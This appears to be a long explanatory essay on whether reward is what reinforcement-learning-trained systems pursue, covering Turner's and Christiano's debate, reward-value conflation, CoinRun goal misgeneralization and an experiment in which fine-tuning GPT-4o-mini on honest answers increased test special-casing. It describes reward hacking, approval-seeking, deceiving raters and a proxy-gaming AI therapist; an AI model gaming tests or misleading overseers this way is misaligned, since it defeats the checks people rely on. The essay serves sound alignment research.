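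The paper writes r for the reward function that expresses a person's terminal goals and r̂ for the proxy that the AI receives. It also uses the value V* of a state, which is the total reward, over and above the long-run average, that the best policy would collect from that state onwards. The proxy conflates reward with value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

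where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Rescaling the rewards by c or shifting them by k doesn't affect which policies come out ahead, so only β matters.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a world with three states. The agent waits in a common state, from which each attempt to move succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to an instrumental state, where it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, and from there it returns to the common state. Suppose that ε is 1/98, so that getting out takes 98 steps on average, and that the terminal goal is worth 100. The proxy below is correct except that it pays 5 in the instrumental state:

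| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.02 | 5 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.01 | 100 |

An agent that keeps going round takes 100 steps per circuit on average. It earns 99 in true reward per circuit, or 0.99 per step, and 1.05 per step by the proxy. An agent that stops in the instrumental state earns 5 per step by the proxy, so a policy that maximizes the proxy will stop there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to cause this under the paper's formal definition. The paper proves that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, once the terminal reward is large enough and ε is small enough.

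The result occurs because, in this world, the agent can't visit the most rewarding state often but can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a step toward it.

Conflation can also arise without anyone shaping the reward by hand. In a common form of reward learning, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a reward function is fitted to best explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge each clip only by the sum of the rewards inside it. If they also consider where each clip leaves the agent, the method infers the wrong rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the reward learned from unlimited data equals V* plus a constant. The instrumental state in the table would then appear to have a reward of 97 when its actual reward is −1. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

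They offer less evidence from practice. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on Atari games, in which an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to get past a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that earns proxy reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end this reward, so the therapist keeps prompting short abstentions and never builds up to longer ones. They acknowledge that their main theorem covers only the three-state world, and that their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

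This work supports Turner's claim as he qualified it in 2025. People shape rewards by hand, and learning methods pick up means along with ends, so in realistic settings nobody can simply read a trainer's goals off the reward function. But the paper assumes that some true reward function does express those goals, and in Go, a reward of +1 for a win comes close to doing so. Turner's original essay went further and concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the average update follows the slope of expected reward. By December 2025 Turner had revised that sentence to conclude only that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained AI's values.

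The theorems don't bear on his prediction about trained systems, because they assume a policy that maximizes the proxy. The agent on the ladder might have been pursuing the learned reward, or the updates might simply have strengthened its tendency to climb and stay put.

In 2022 Turner also concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and concentrate instead on growing good cognition inside the network. The three claims don't support giving up that search. In the leap-year example, the updates make the mistaken program more likely whether or not the model cares about reward, so developers still have to find and fix the faulty test.

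### Turner's answers to the selection argument

The main challenge to Turner's prediction is Christiano's argument that training favours policies that reason about reward because they score higher. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, as in the maze with red doors, so selection for reward can't explain why a robot rewarded for putting trash away would care about reward rather than trash. Like Mikulik, he also cites evolution as a counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something produces a system that pursues it.

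In the robot with two weights, if reward and trash always coincide and the network computes both statements every time, w₁ and w₂ receive identical updates and stay equal throughout training. Now suppose the trainer has poor eyesight and, in 5 out of every 100 rewarded cases, presses the button for a child's toy. If the network predicts these mistakes, w₂ increases in all 100 cases and w₁ in only 95. The trainer will also miss some trash and give no reward for it. Under the simple rule, a reward of 0 changes nothing, but practical methods usually subtract the average reward first. An unrewarded pick-up then lowers w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged, provided the network predicted no reward.

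Turner's answer is thus complete only when reward and the task never diverge, and Christiano thought they nearly always diverge a little. Where they do, training favours predicting reward, although it may take a long time to remove the interest in trash. Until then, a policy has some of each. Turner expected something similar, since he thought intelligent agents would have secondary, weaker values concerning reward. He and Christiano still disagree about which of the two would dominate, and whether the word "primarily" in Turner's prediction is right depends on the answer.

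Mismatches between reward and the task don't single out reward itself, either. The trainer's approval, the press of the button and the number stored in the computer all accompany reward even when the object is a toy. Redwood Research calls systems with motivations of this kind "fitness-seekers" and considers some of these motivations at least as plausible as caring about reward in particular. A system that cared only about the trainer's approval might not count as a reward optimizer, so Turner's prediction could be literally true even if something very like the feared outcome happened.

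Turner's other answer is that "this policy would score better" doesn't describe how training would produce the policy. Christiano had called one network's lower loss a mechanistic reason to expect training to produce it. Turner replied that a mechanistic explanation has to trace the causes that make something happen, and that a higher score explains at most why it should happen. He gave an example of such an explanation. An agent in a maze gets reward for moving right when the exit is on the right. In other mazes, a wall is on the right, and moving that way fails. To raise the probability of going right in the first case but not the second, the updates have to build computations that distinguish exits from walls. No similar pressure builds a computation about the memory location that stores the reward, because knowing about it wouldn't help the agent choose a direction.

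The path training takes can change the result. The 2022 LessWrong discussion of *Models don't get reward* describes two policies that earn equal reward, one of which would do terribly if it were slightly less competent. Gradient descent is less likely to reach that policy, even though both earn the same reward in the end, because it improves policies gradually and the less competent versions score badly.

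The maze example works because the exit's position alone determines the reward. When people or a reward model rate a language model's answers, the reward can also depend on the grader. If one grader gives higher scores to confident answers and another to cautious ones, a network has to tell the graders apart to score well with both, and the updates can build that computation for the same reason that they build a wall detector. So Turner is right to ask for a causal path, but some kinds of training can provide one.

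The demand also applies to his own account, and he hasn't measured a chain of causes leading from particular updates to an AI that values a clean room. He acknowledged that describing gradients in English might mislead, and said his model seemed better than the usual one, though he wasn't certain it was right. He still thought selection arguments were useful for suggesting possible failures, which researchers should then check against how training works.

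### What Turner corrected

Turner has revised the essay's argument in three places. In the original version, he argued that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and that an agent with no thoughts about reward would not become a reward optimizer because credit assignment would have nothing to strengthen. Christiano's GPT-3 example counted against this. On 15 November 2022, Turner wrote that the original description was not true in general. In the edited essay, he says that reward makes certain kinds of action more probable in certain kinds of situation, and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network.

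The robot example shows why Turner had to make the change. Suppose another weight, u, controls how well the network predicts reward, and that prediction affects the robot's choice through w₂. Training changes u in proportion to w₂. If w₂ is 0.01, a rewarded action moves u by 0.0005, a hundredth of the 0.05 in the earlier example. Training can therefore develop a computation that has hardly any influence yet, but only slowly. Turner kept a weaker version of his original idea, that networks more easily learn things that build on what they already do. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can quickly learn to run from large furry animals in general.

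In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, though he had written in 2022 that its main lessons probably applied more widely. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2024, cites the writer Gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. Methods that plan with a model of the world are the hardest cases for Turner. The narrower scope still covers much of language model training, because PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods.

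The December 2025 correction matters most for Turner's prediction. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began pursuing it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. When asked in 2022 why a young agent wouldn't think "if I put the trash away, I will get reward", he replied by asking why it wouldn't think "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue". This is a fair reply for a network that starts from random weights. But a pretrained language model already has the concept of reward, and what it has read gives it more reason to associate its training with reward than with blue walls.

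Turner said he had been picturing a robot whose trainer presses a button, and hadn't understood how much language models already know when reinforcement learning starts. His 2022 essay did say that he hadn't analysed that case. He now accepts that such a model may already have thoughts about reward, which training can strengthen. He considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. In the robot example, this means that w₂ no longer has to start at zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how large it becomes in a real model.

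## Proposals for describing training more exactly

Turner renamed reward "cognition-updater" to see whether a familiar fear about AI would still seem plausible without the pleasant word. McDermott (1976) had proposed a similar test in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He complained that his fellow AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", then treated the names as evidence of what the parts did. He advised anyone who had called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves or anyone else that it did some part of understanding.

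Some people have followed McDermott and tried to describe gradient descent without words that imply goals. Others keep those words but insist on specifying what has the goal.

### Removing the goal words

McDermott found it liberating to name code after its purpose in ordinary programming, where the programmer already knows how to do the task. But nobody knew how to write a program that understands, so naming a program for understanding assumed what the researcher had to show. Besides G0034, he suggested names that describe the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Readers could then judge whether finding intersections in a network of nodes amounts to understanding.

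McDermott included himself in the criticism, as Ireson-Paine points out in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, used the word "contexts" for multiple databases. He called that dumb, because it made understanding a sentence in context sound easy. His phrase for such names was "wishful mnemonics". The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase for one of the fallacies she found in current thinking about AI.

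In 2024 Turner applied McDermott's criticism to the vocabulary of alignment. He lists "reward", "agent", "objective", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "inner goal" among his suspect terms, along with ordinary machine learning terms such as "training" and "hallucination". He objects to the phrase "AIs are incentivized to" because it reverses cause and effect. An incentive works on someone who foresees it and acts to get it. In a policy-gradient update, the action comes first, then the reward, and then the change to the weights.

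The list also includes "discount rate", the number by which training shrinks rewards that arrive later. If it multiplies them by 0.9 for each step of delay, a reward ten steps away strengthens the present action only 35% as much as an immediate one would. Training uses the 0.9 in its updates, and nothing copies it into whatever planning the network does, but a reader could easily conclude that the trained AI will weigh its own future in the same way. The AI may still act impatiently, since training gave less support to actions whose rewards came late.

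Turner accepts that some of these terms are useful and that people need shared words to communicate. He mainly asks readers to replace them in their own thinking. He suggests "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations" in place of "optimal".

Sam Ringer's post *Models don't get reward* (2022) criticizes an argument that suits this test. The argument is that people reward a model when they approve of its actions, that they can be deceived into approving, and that models will exploit this to get more reward and so become deceptive. If we replace "reward" with "G0034", people enter a G0034 when they approve of an action, and G0034 multiplies the change to the weights. These facts don't imply that the model will try to get more G0034, so this is a bad argument for expecting deception. Christiano's argument is better, and it survives the replacement because it never depended on the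 word "reward". When an action's G0034 doesn't match how well the action does the task, a policy that predicts G0034 and acts on the prediction will still score higher.

Ringer says he misunderstood reinforcement learning until he saw that the model never receives the reward. He describes training as the model would experience it if it were conscious. The model wakes up with no memories, does some things, and falls unconscious, then wakes up again with no memories, slightly more likely to do some things than before. He compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do, and killing the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. He recommends thinking of reinforcement learning as selection rather than incentive, and checking any argument about AI by rewriting it without the word "reward".

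Ringer found the new wording useful for thinking about a well-known experiment. An agent earned reward for reaching a coin that always lay towards the right of its level, and when researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. Ringer had pictured an agent that wanted the coin and then somehow wanted to go right. In terms of selection, the rewards had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, so either could result. But he already knew the result when he changed his wording, so the example shows that the wording helped him explain the behaviour, not whether it would have helped him predict it.

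Ringer also thinks it should be obvious that a model's learned goal won't be to get more reward, because the model doesn't see the reward. Mikulik made the same inference, and it fails in both cases because a network can represent something it never receives. One reader added that programmers can give a model the reward as an input, though common methods don't.

"Selection" has misleading associations too. Breeders keep or discard whole dogs, while backpropagation computes a separate change for every weight in a single network. The word also makes it easy to assume that training will find whatever would score best. Ringer writes that reinforcement learning will "obviously" exert selection pressure towards a model whose internal goal closely matches the overseer's reward, but that depends on whether training has a path to such a model, as a commenter on *Models don't get reward* objected.

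### Whether the words mislead experts

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, agreed that the terms on Turner's list are suggestive, but thought they do little harm to people who have worked with them technically for long enough to drop the everyday meanings. Another commenter had seen the confusions mostly among junior people, and blamed the way the field recruits, with beginners explaining it to newer beginners by analogy.

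Turner's own history is some evidence against this reply, because he held the mistaken belief during his doctorate, when he thought about reward functions at length, as he writes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Studying theory may do little to prevent the mistake, since theory defines the problem as maximizing expected reward, and a student can prove theorems about the best possible policy without ever looking at an update. Someone who writes the training code has to multiply the gradient by the reward, and is more likely to notice that the reward is used nowhere else. So Greenblatt could be right about practitioners and wrong about experts in general. But one doctorate can't establish how common the mistake is, and the commenters offered only impressions of the people they had met.

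The mistake also appears in print. Turner quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner calls this nonsense. A commenter agreed that Bostrom was wrong, but thought he had confused "this policy is optimized for X" with "this policy is optimal for X". In the toy example with a single weight, three steps of gradient descent optimize the weight for low loss but bring it only to 1.464, while the optimum is 3. If the commenter is right, new names won't fix the problem, because a reader can just as easily mistake "optimized for G0034" for "optimal for G0034".

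Philosophers of biology have had almost the same argument. In a 2009 book, Peter Godfrey-Smith warned that thinking of evolution as a contest between agents with goals and strategies is a trap, useful in places but hard to stop. Dennett, whose intentional stance defends such talk, replied that he had expected the book to give many examples of this thinking going wrong and found none. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, sides with Godfrey-Smith but accepts that such a severe warning needs actual cases in which the habit misled biologists.

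By that standard the AI critics have some evidence, since Turner and Ringer each describe being misled. They have more trouble showing that important conclusions depend on the wording. Turner wrote that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to "subtle word games". Greenblatt asked whether this was true of a detailed scenario by Cotra, in which an AI trained on human approval eventually gains by overthrowing human control. Turner said it was true of a substantial part. Greenblatt answered that the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced throughout with a phrase like "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Ringer partly changed his mind after rewriting the idea in terms of selection. He no longer thought it certain that an AI would play along with its training for reward, but he still thought it could happen if training first made the AI goal-directed.

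### Saying whose target it is

A commenter on Turner's 2022 essay proposed a smaller change, which was to keep the term "optimization target" but always specify whether the target is the reinforcement learning algorithm's or the policy's. People would avoid referring to the "agent's" target, because "agent" can mean either. The commenter disliked Turner's title for implying that there is only one target, and compared it to telling evolutionary biologists that, since humans don't pursue fitness, evolution doesn't optimize for it.

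Separating the algorithm's target from the policy's target clears up some disputes. "Reinforcement learning maximizes reward" then describes the algorithm's target and leaves the policy's target open. If Bengio and Turner did talk past each other at the workshop, they could have found out quickly by using these terms. The commenter also predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if questioned in this vocabulary, which a survey could test. Turner later admitted he had been imprecise about policies and agents, and said he meant to argue against calling policy networks "agents" at all.

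The proposal assumes that a policy has a target, and the commenter made the prediction conditional on that assumption. A policy made of many separate habits might not have one. The terms also don't distinguish what a policy pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means, and the commenter doubted that this distinction is clear even in humans.

Biologists have a similar distinction. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha separates treating organisms as agents from treating natural selection as one. A biologist treats a cactus as an agent when saying that its goal is to survive and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha considers this way of describing organisms well founded but thinks that treating natural selection as an agent often leads to confusion. Okasha finds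 no theoretical reason to believe that natural selection maximizes fitness in general.

He also argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants fail this condition because genes in their mitochondria make them male-sterile, which helps those genes spread but cannot be understood as a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, and that we regard people as agents despite a good deal of inner conflict.

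Okasha's verdicts change when applied to AI. Natural selection has no written objective, but gradient descent has a loss in its code, and with small enough steps its average update lowers that loss. We therefore have a firmer basis for saying that gradient descent has a target than for saying that evolution does. A network trained on a single loss also seems to pass the test of unity easily, because every weight changed to reduce the same number. But passing shows very little about what is inside the network, since a cactus also passes and has no concept of herbivores. As Wilson notes, even where Okasha counts such descriptions as objective, the traits they rest on are usually not psychological. We could know that a network's parts are there because they lowered the loss without knowing whether the network represents the loss or cares about it.

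### Selective and predictive processes

In *Optimisation* (May 2026), Raymond Douglas distinguishes two ways that something can reliably achieve a result. Either predictions about how to achieve the result guide its behaviour, or some process selected its behaviour for achieving it. A hacker breaks into a secure system through prediction, while bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic through selection. Among his AI examples, a program that plays Connect Four by searching through future moves is predictive, and gradient descent on Atari games is selective. AlphaZero is a mixture, because it trains its policy on games it has played out itself.

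Douglas thinks people are prone to see intention everywhere, much as they see faces, and he warns of three mistakes that follow. They may expect a selected behaviour to keep achieving its result in new situations, though such behaviour often generalizes poorly. They may think something intended the result. Or they may underestimate how well adapted a behaviour is because they see no thinking behind it. For example, a reformer may scrap a tradition that nobody can explain but that generations of trial and error have shaped.

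Douglas gives the example of political extremists, who sometimes claim that the system is designed to stop people from ever owning a house, so that they are easier to control. He thinks the extremists are often correct that things are suspiciously well arranged against them. But they overestimate how much of it anyone designed, and so they imagine a group that could simply decide to change it.

Readers questioned whether gradient descent should be grouped with the bacteria. One pointed out that selection normally needs a varied population from which some members survive, and that gradient descent has no pool of candidates. Another replied that the two look alike "with a squint", since both move locally through an enormous space of designs with little or no foresight, and gradient descent can be pictured as selection among all the possible small steps. The answer depends partly on the kind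 of training. Pretraining involves no competing candidates, while GRPO does compare a pool of candidates, but these are responses from a single network.

Predictive optimization may also involve selection. One reader asked whether prediction is just selection that happens internally, since a person who plans also considers several possibilities and keeps the best. Another answered that a predictive optimizer may well contain selective parts, but that its defining feature is having beliefs about the outside world. Abram Demski's earlier essay "Selection vs Control" instead distinguishes a selection process, which can try out and compare many candidates, from a controller, which has a single run and must steer within it, as a thermostat does. The Connect Four program compares thousands of moves, so its search resembles Demski's selection even though Douglas calls it predictive.

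The Connect Four program and a policy-gradient update reject bad candidates at different points, and this difference is useful for forecasting what an AI will do. The program rejects a losing move inside its own model of the game, before playing it, so it can avoid a loss that has never occurred in its games. A policy-gradient update can make a bad response less likely only after the policy has produced it. Selective training can still create a network that predicts outcomes and plans, which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer.

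Douglas counts a process as predictive if a predicting entity built it, even if the process itself makes no predictions. The people who design a training run predict which data and rewards will give them the product they want. By his definition, then, a training run as a whole is another mixture, combining people's predictions with updates that make none.

### One case described in three ways

Suppose a company trains a model to answer factual questions and pays people to rate the answers. The raters can't check the facts, and they prefer answers that sound confident. On familiar questions the model's best guess is right 95% of the time, and on doubtful ones 60% of the time. Later the company replaces the raters with an automatic fact-checker. It gives +1 for a confident true answer, −1 for a confident false one, and 0.3 for any answer that admits uncertainty. The average rewards are:

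| Answer | From the raters | From the fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, on a familiar question | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Confident, on a doubtful question | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hedged, on either | 0.6 | 0.3 |

While the raters set the rewards, the model's false answers are a side effect of training. A confident true answer and a confident false one both earn 0.8, so the model would lose no reward by telling the truth whenever it knew it. These rewards don't support the claim that *training wants the model to mislead people*. It would be different if raters preferred the falsehoods themselves, for example because they were flattering.

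The sentence also leads to no clear prediction about the fact-checker. If the want belongs to the update process, it disappears when the scores change. If it belongs to the network, the model may keep trying to mislead and look for false claims that the checker misses. The company's staff presumably never wanted it. A company that blamed "training" also wouldn't know what to repair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, lists several places where errors can enter such training, including the reward model that stands in for people's preferences and the optimization of the language model itself.

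A second description is that *the updates made confident phrasing more probable*. It implies that the model will behave the same on the day the fact-checker arrives, because its weights haven't changed yet. As updates continue, confident phrasing should stay common on familiar questions, where its reward is 0.9 compared with 0.3 for the alternative, and decline on doubtful ones, where its reward is 0.2 compared with 0.3. This assumes that the network can distinguish the two kinds of question. If it can't, confident phrasing may persist on both.

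This description can also be used to estimate how quickly the model's answers change. Suppose a single adjustable number controls the share of confident answers on doubtful questions, through the same S-shaped formula as in the earlier toy calculation. With a step size of 1, the share falls from 90% to 50% in about 130 updates. If the raters had already pushed it to 99.9%, falling to 50% would take about 10,000 updates, because the model would hardly ever produce a hedged answer for the fact-checker to reward. The description doesn't reveal what the network computes when it writes a confident answer, so it gives little guidance on how the model will answer questions unlike those in training.

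The third description is that *the policy seeks approval*. If so, the model's behaviour could change before a single update, as soon as it learned that a program now scores its answers. It might hedge on doubtful questions, and it might also state doubtful claims in a form that it expects the checker to pass. Updates could lead a model with no interest in approval to phrase claims this way, but only after it had happened to give such an answer and received a good score. An approval-seeking model that doesn't know about the change will go on sounding confident, as a model with only a habit would.

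Describing a model as seeking approval doesn't specify whose approval it seeks. A model that cares about pleasing people has no direct reason to care about a program's score, and it may keep giving users the confident answers they like. The description also leaves open whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

The company could compare the last two descriptions by freezing the weights, telling the model truthfully that a fact-checker has replaced the raters, and watching what it does. A fixed habit of confident phrasing would continue, while a policy that seeks the current judge's approval should adapt. Adaptation would not prove that the model seeks approval, however, because a model that merely follows instructions might take the news as a request to be careful and adapt as well.

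The second and third descriptions can both be true, since one concerns the updates and the other concerns the network they produced. Ringer makes the same distinction when he rewrites the argument about deception. In his first version, people reward behaviour that they would reject if they knew more, and the updates reinforce it. In the second, training produces a model that actually aims at some internal measure close to the overseer's score, and deception is one way to raise that measure. The fact-checker would correct the first problem directly, though slowly, but with the second it might only change whom the model tries to satisfy.

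### Translations of common phrases

Most people will go on using the short phrases, and they can do so safely if they know what each one stands for.

| Phrase | What happens in the procedure | Mistaken inference |
|---|---|---|
| "The model gets a reward" | A function scores the output, and the score sets the size and direction of the weight change | The network receives something that it can enjoy |
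| "The model is incentivized to do X" | Outputs containing X score higher, so updates make X more probable | The network foresees the score and does X to get it |
| "Training wants X" | Updates tend to raise a score that usually goes with X | Training will find some way to reach X |
| "The model learned to please the raters" | Responses that raters scored highly became more probable | The network has an idea of the raters and will try to please whoever replaces them |
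| "The policy is optimized for reward" | Updates followed the slope of expected reward from one starting point | No other policy would earn more |
| "Training selected for X" | One network changed in small steps, and the steps that raised the score also increased X | Many networks competed and the best one won |

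## Does selecting for an outcome produce a system that aims at it?

Many predictions about AI rest on the inference that if training selects for X, the trained system will want X. If X is reward, the system should pursue reward, and if X is helpfulness, it should want to help. This inference goes from which changes to the weights raised a score during training to what the finished network will do in situations that training never covered. To test it, we need cases where we know what a process selected for and can observe how its product behaves in new situations.

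### Evolution as a test case

Natural selection is the example people cite most often. Over hundreds of millions of years, it favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on copies of one's genes, including through relatives. Humans can understand this concept, but they mostly want other things. They use contraception, for example, and hardly anyone minds that it reduces their fitness.

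Turner uses the example of evolution to argue against the idea that selecting for reward produces a system that wants it. In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same example to argue that attempts to align AI by gradient descent will fail. They reason that if evolution didn't produce creatures that want fitness, developers who train an AI to behave well can't expect it to want what they want.

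Turner finds the evolution analogy reassuring and Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming because they apply it to different outcomes. Turner applies it to reward, and few people want an AI that cares about reward above all, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to good behaviour. Anyone who uses evolution to argue against reward-seeking has to accept that it counts equally against learned helpfulness. The analogy also doesn't show what the system will want instead, which is their main disagreement.

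*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests why selecting for an outcome so often produces a system that wants something else. A hard goal, such as leaving many descendants, usually comes with easier ones, such as eating rich food. A creature gets feedback on food several times a day, but on descendants only a few times in its life, if ever. The paper cites earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often score higher on the true reward when they train on a stand-in for it.

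### Objections to the evolution argument

Christiano objects that people do want descendants, and that they would want them more if selection continued. Effective contraception has existed for only a few generations, so selection has had little time to act on people who can have sex without having children. Suppose that a tenth of a population strongly wants children and has three surviving children each, that everyone else has 1.8, and that the desire passes perfectly from parent to child. After five generations, the group that wants children would make up 59% of the population. Real inheritance is much less reliable, but selection would still favor the desire for children. On this view, modern humans are like a network that has just been moved to a new environment and has not yet been trained there.

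That weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. In the example, the desire that spreads is a desire for children, and a person who has it may still not care about copies of their genes. Developers who rely on further training also need to notice the difference while they are still in control and before it does serious harm.

A 2026 proposal uses selective breeding, rather than natural selection, as the analogy for AI training. Breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and decide which behaviour to favour. People bred dogs from wolves partly for good behaviour around humans, with fairly encouraging results. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and strong hormonal responses to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Even by the proposal's account, this may not be enough for a very powerful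 system, since superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners who play with them more.

Selective breeding is a better match for training than natural selection is, because a person chooses the target. The inference from selecting for an outcome to producing a system that aims at it also partly succeeds here, since dogs do seem attached to people. But breeders have never had to learn how dogs would behave if they had more power than their owners.

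Another difference, according to the proposal, is that nothing in a genome represents the concept of fitness, so evolution could not easily attach a desire to it. A language model can define fitness and describe the character its developers want it to have, so training can connect the concept of that character to the model's behaviour. The model also has a concept of reward, which training could connect to behaviour too.

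### Whether the mathematics is the same

Some people defend the evolution analogy by arguing that, under simplifying assumptions, mutation and selection amount to gradient descent with small steps. For example, suppose w starts at 0 on the earlier loss (w − 3)², where the slope is −6, and each mutation randomly adds or subtracts 0.01. The mutant replaces its parent with probability 0.5, plus any decrease in the loss or minus any increase. The helpful mutation then survives with probability 0.56 and the harmful one with probability 0.44. On average, w moves by 0.0006 per mutation, exactly as far as a gradient descent step with a step size of 0.0001.

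Critics reply that the resemblance holds only on average. Each surviving mutation here moves w by 0.01, about 17 times the average movement, and many move it in the wrong direction. The random variation in gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples and has a different pattern. A population can also split into separate lineages, as species do, while an ordinary training run follows one network. The defender's model avoids such splits by assuming that the population keeps mixing its genes.

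The inference about wants depends more on what the steps change. Natural selection changes genomes, which help build brains, and people then learn what they like, as when they come to like ice cream by eating it. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce the behaviour, with no stage of growth and learning in between, so developers who control the training data influence the result more directly than evolution did. But direct influence over behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. The human case therefore shows that the inference can fail, but gives very little idea of how often it fails for neural networks.

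### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin experiment that Ringer tried to explain. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always next to a wall at the far right during training. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that only coincided with the rewarded outcome during training.

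Success rates alone can hide the failure, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins on its way even if it doesn't want them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The paper attributes the small difference to skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also checked which wrong goal had formed, since "move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the training levels. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and continued right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The same reward therefore produced a policy that acted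 as though it wanted to go right and a critic that assigned high value to being at the wall.

In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, though half were useless, treating keys as the goal rather than as a means of opening chests.

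These agents clearly weren't aiming at what the researchers had rewarded, but it is less clear that selection failed, because running right had earned just as much reward in training. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. We can still infer that training produces a system that does what earned reward across all the training situations, but not which of the goals that fit this behavior the system will have.

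The CoinRun experiment also doesn't show that the agents contained a goal in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues meant, because the researchers judged goals by behaviour. In a simple grid world, they tested whether an agent's path was better explained by its heading for some square or by its following an arbitrary fixed rule. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a path was goal-directed when it led to where the goal had been during training, and about 7% when the agent got stuck after its starting point was moved. This test is close to Dennett's standard. The researchers say they didn't demonstrate an internal search for ways to reach a goal.

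We also can't apply the result directly to language models. The CoinRun agents learned from pixels and had never read anything about coins or games. A language model may infer from its instructions that the coin is the point of the game. It may also infer who places the coins, which would give it more possible goals.

### Training on honest answers and getting more cheating

In CoinRun, the researchers changed the environment after training. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (August 2025) describes an experiment, suggested by Turner, in which the researchers trained and evaluated GPT-4o-mini on the same kind of problem. Each problem was a short programming task with an incorrect test. A solution could pass every test only by handling the incorrect one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

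The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, discarded every hack, and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 answers without hacks. They then trained the model to reproduce these answers when given an ordinary prompt, without the instruction that encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more than it had before training. When they kept the original instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell.

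The likely explanation is in the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. Of the 146 examples, half mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning included the option of working around the mistake, but the function it then wrote was correct. Training on this example makes both the correct function and reasoning about a workaround more probable. Without the instruction, the model would have produced such reasoning less often.

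Turner counts the result as a success for his view that training strengthens the computations behind an action as well as the action. A commenter pointed out that the experiment tests something narrower, because the training text contained the reasoning and so the updates raised the probability of those words directly. This doesn't show whether updates also strengthen the hidden computations that originally produced the words, since gradient descent makes whichever changes most easily raise the words' probability. Training on the answers with the reasoning removed would help separate the two effects, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

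So although the researchers selected only honest answers, "training selected for honesty" would poorly describe what the updates did. The training was supervised fine-tuning on a small set of answers to one type of problem, with no reward involved. The effect also depended on the starting model. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before the training. The researchers think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result matters for developers who plan to prevent cheating by detecting every instance of it, because perfect detection would not have been enough here.

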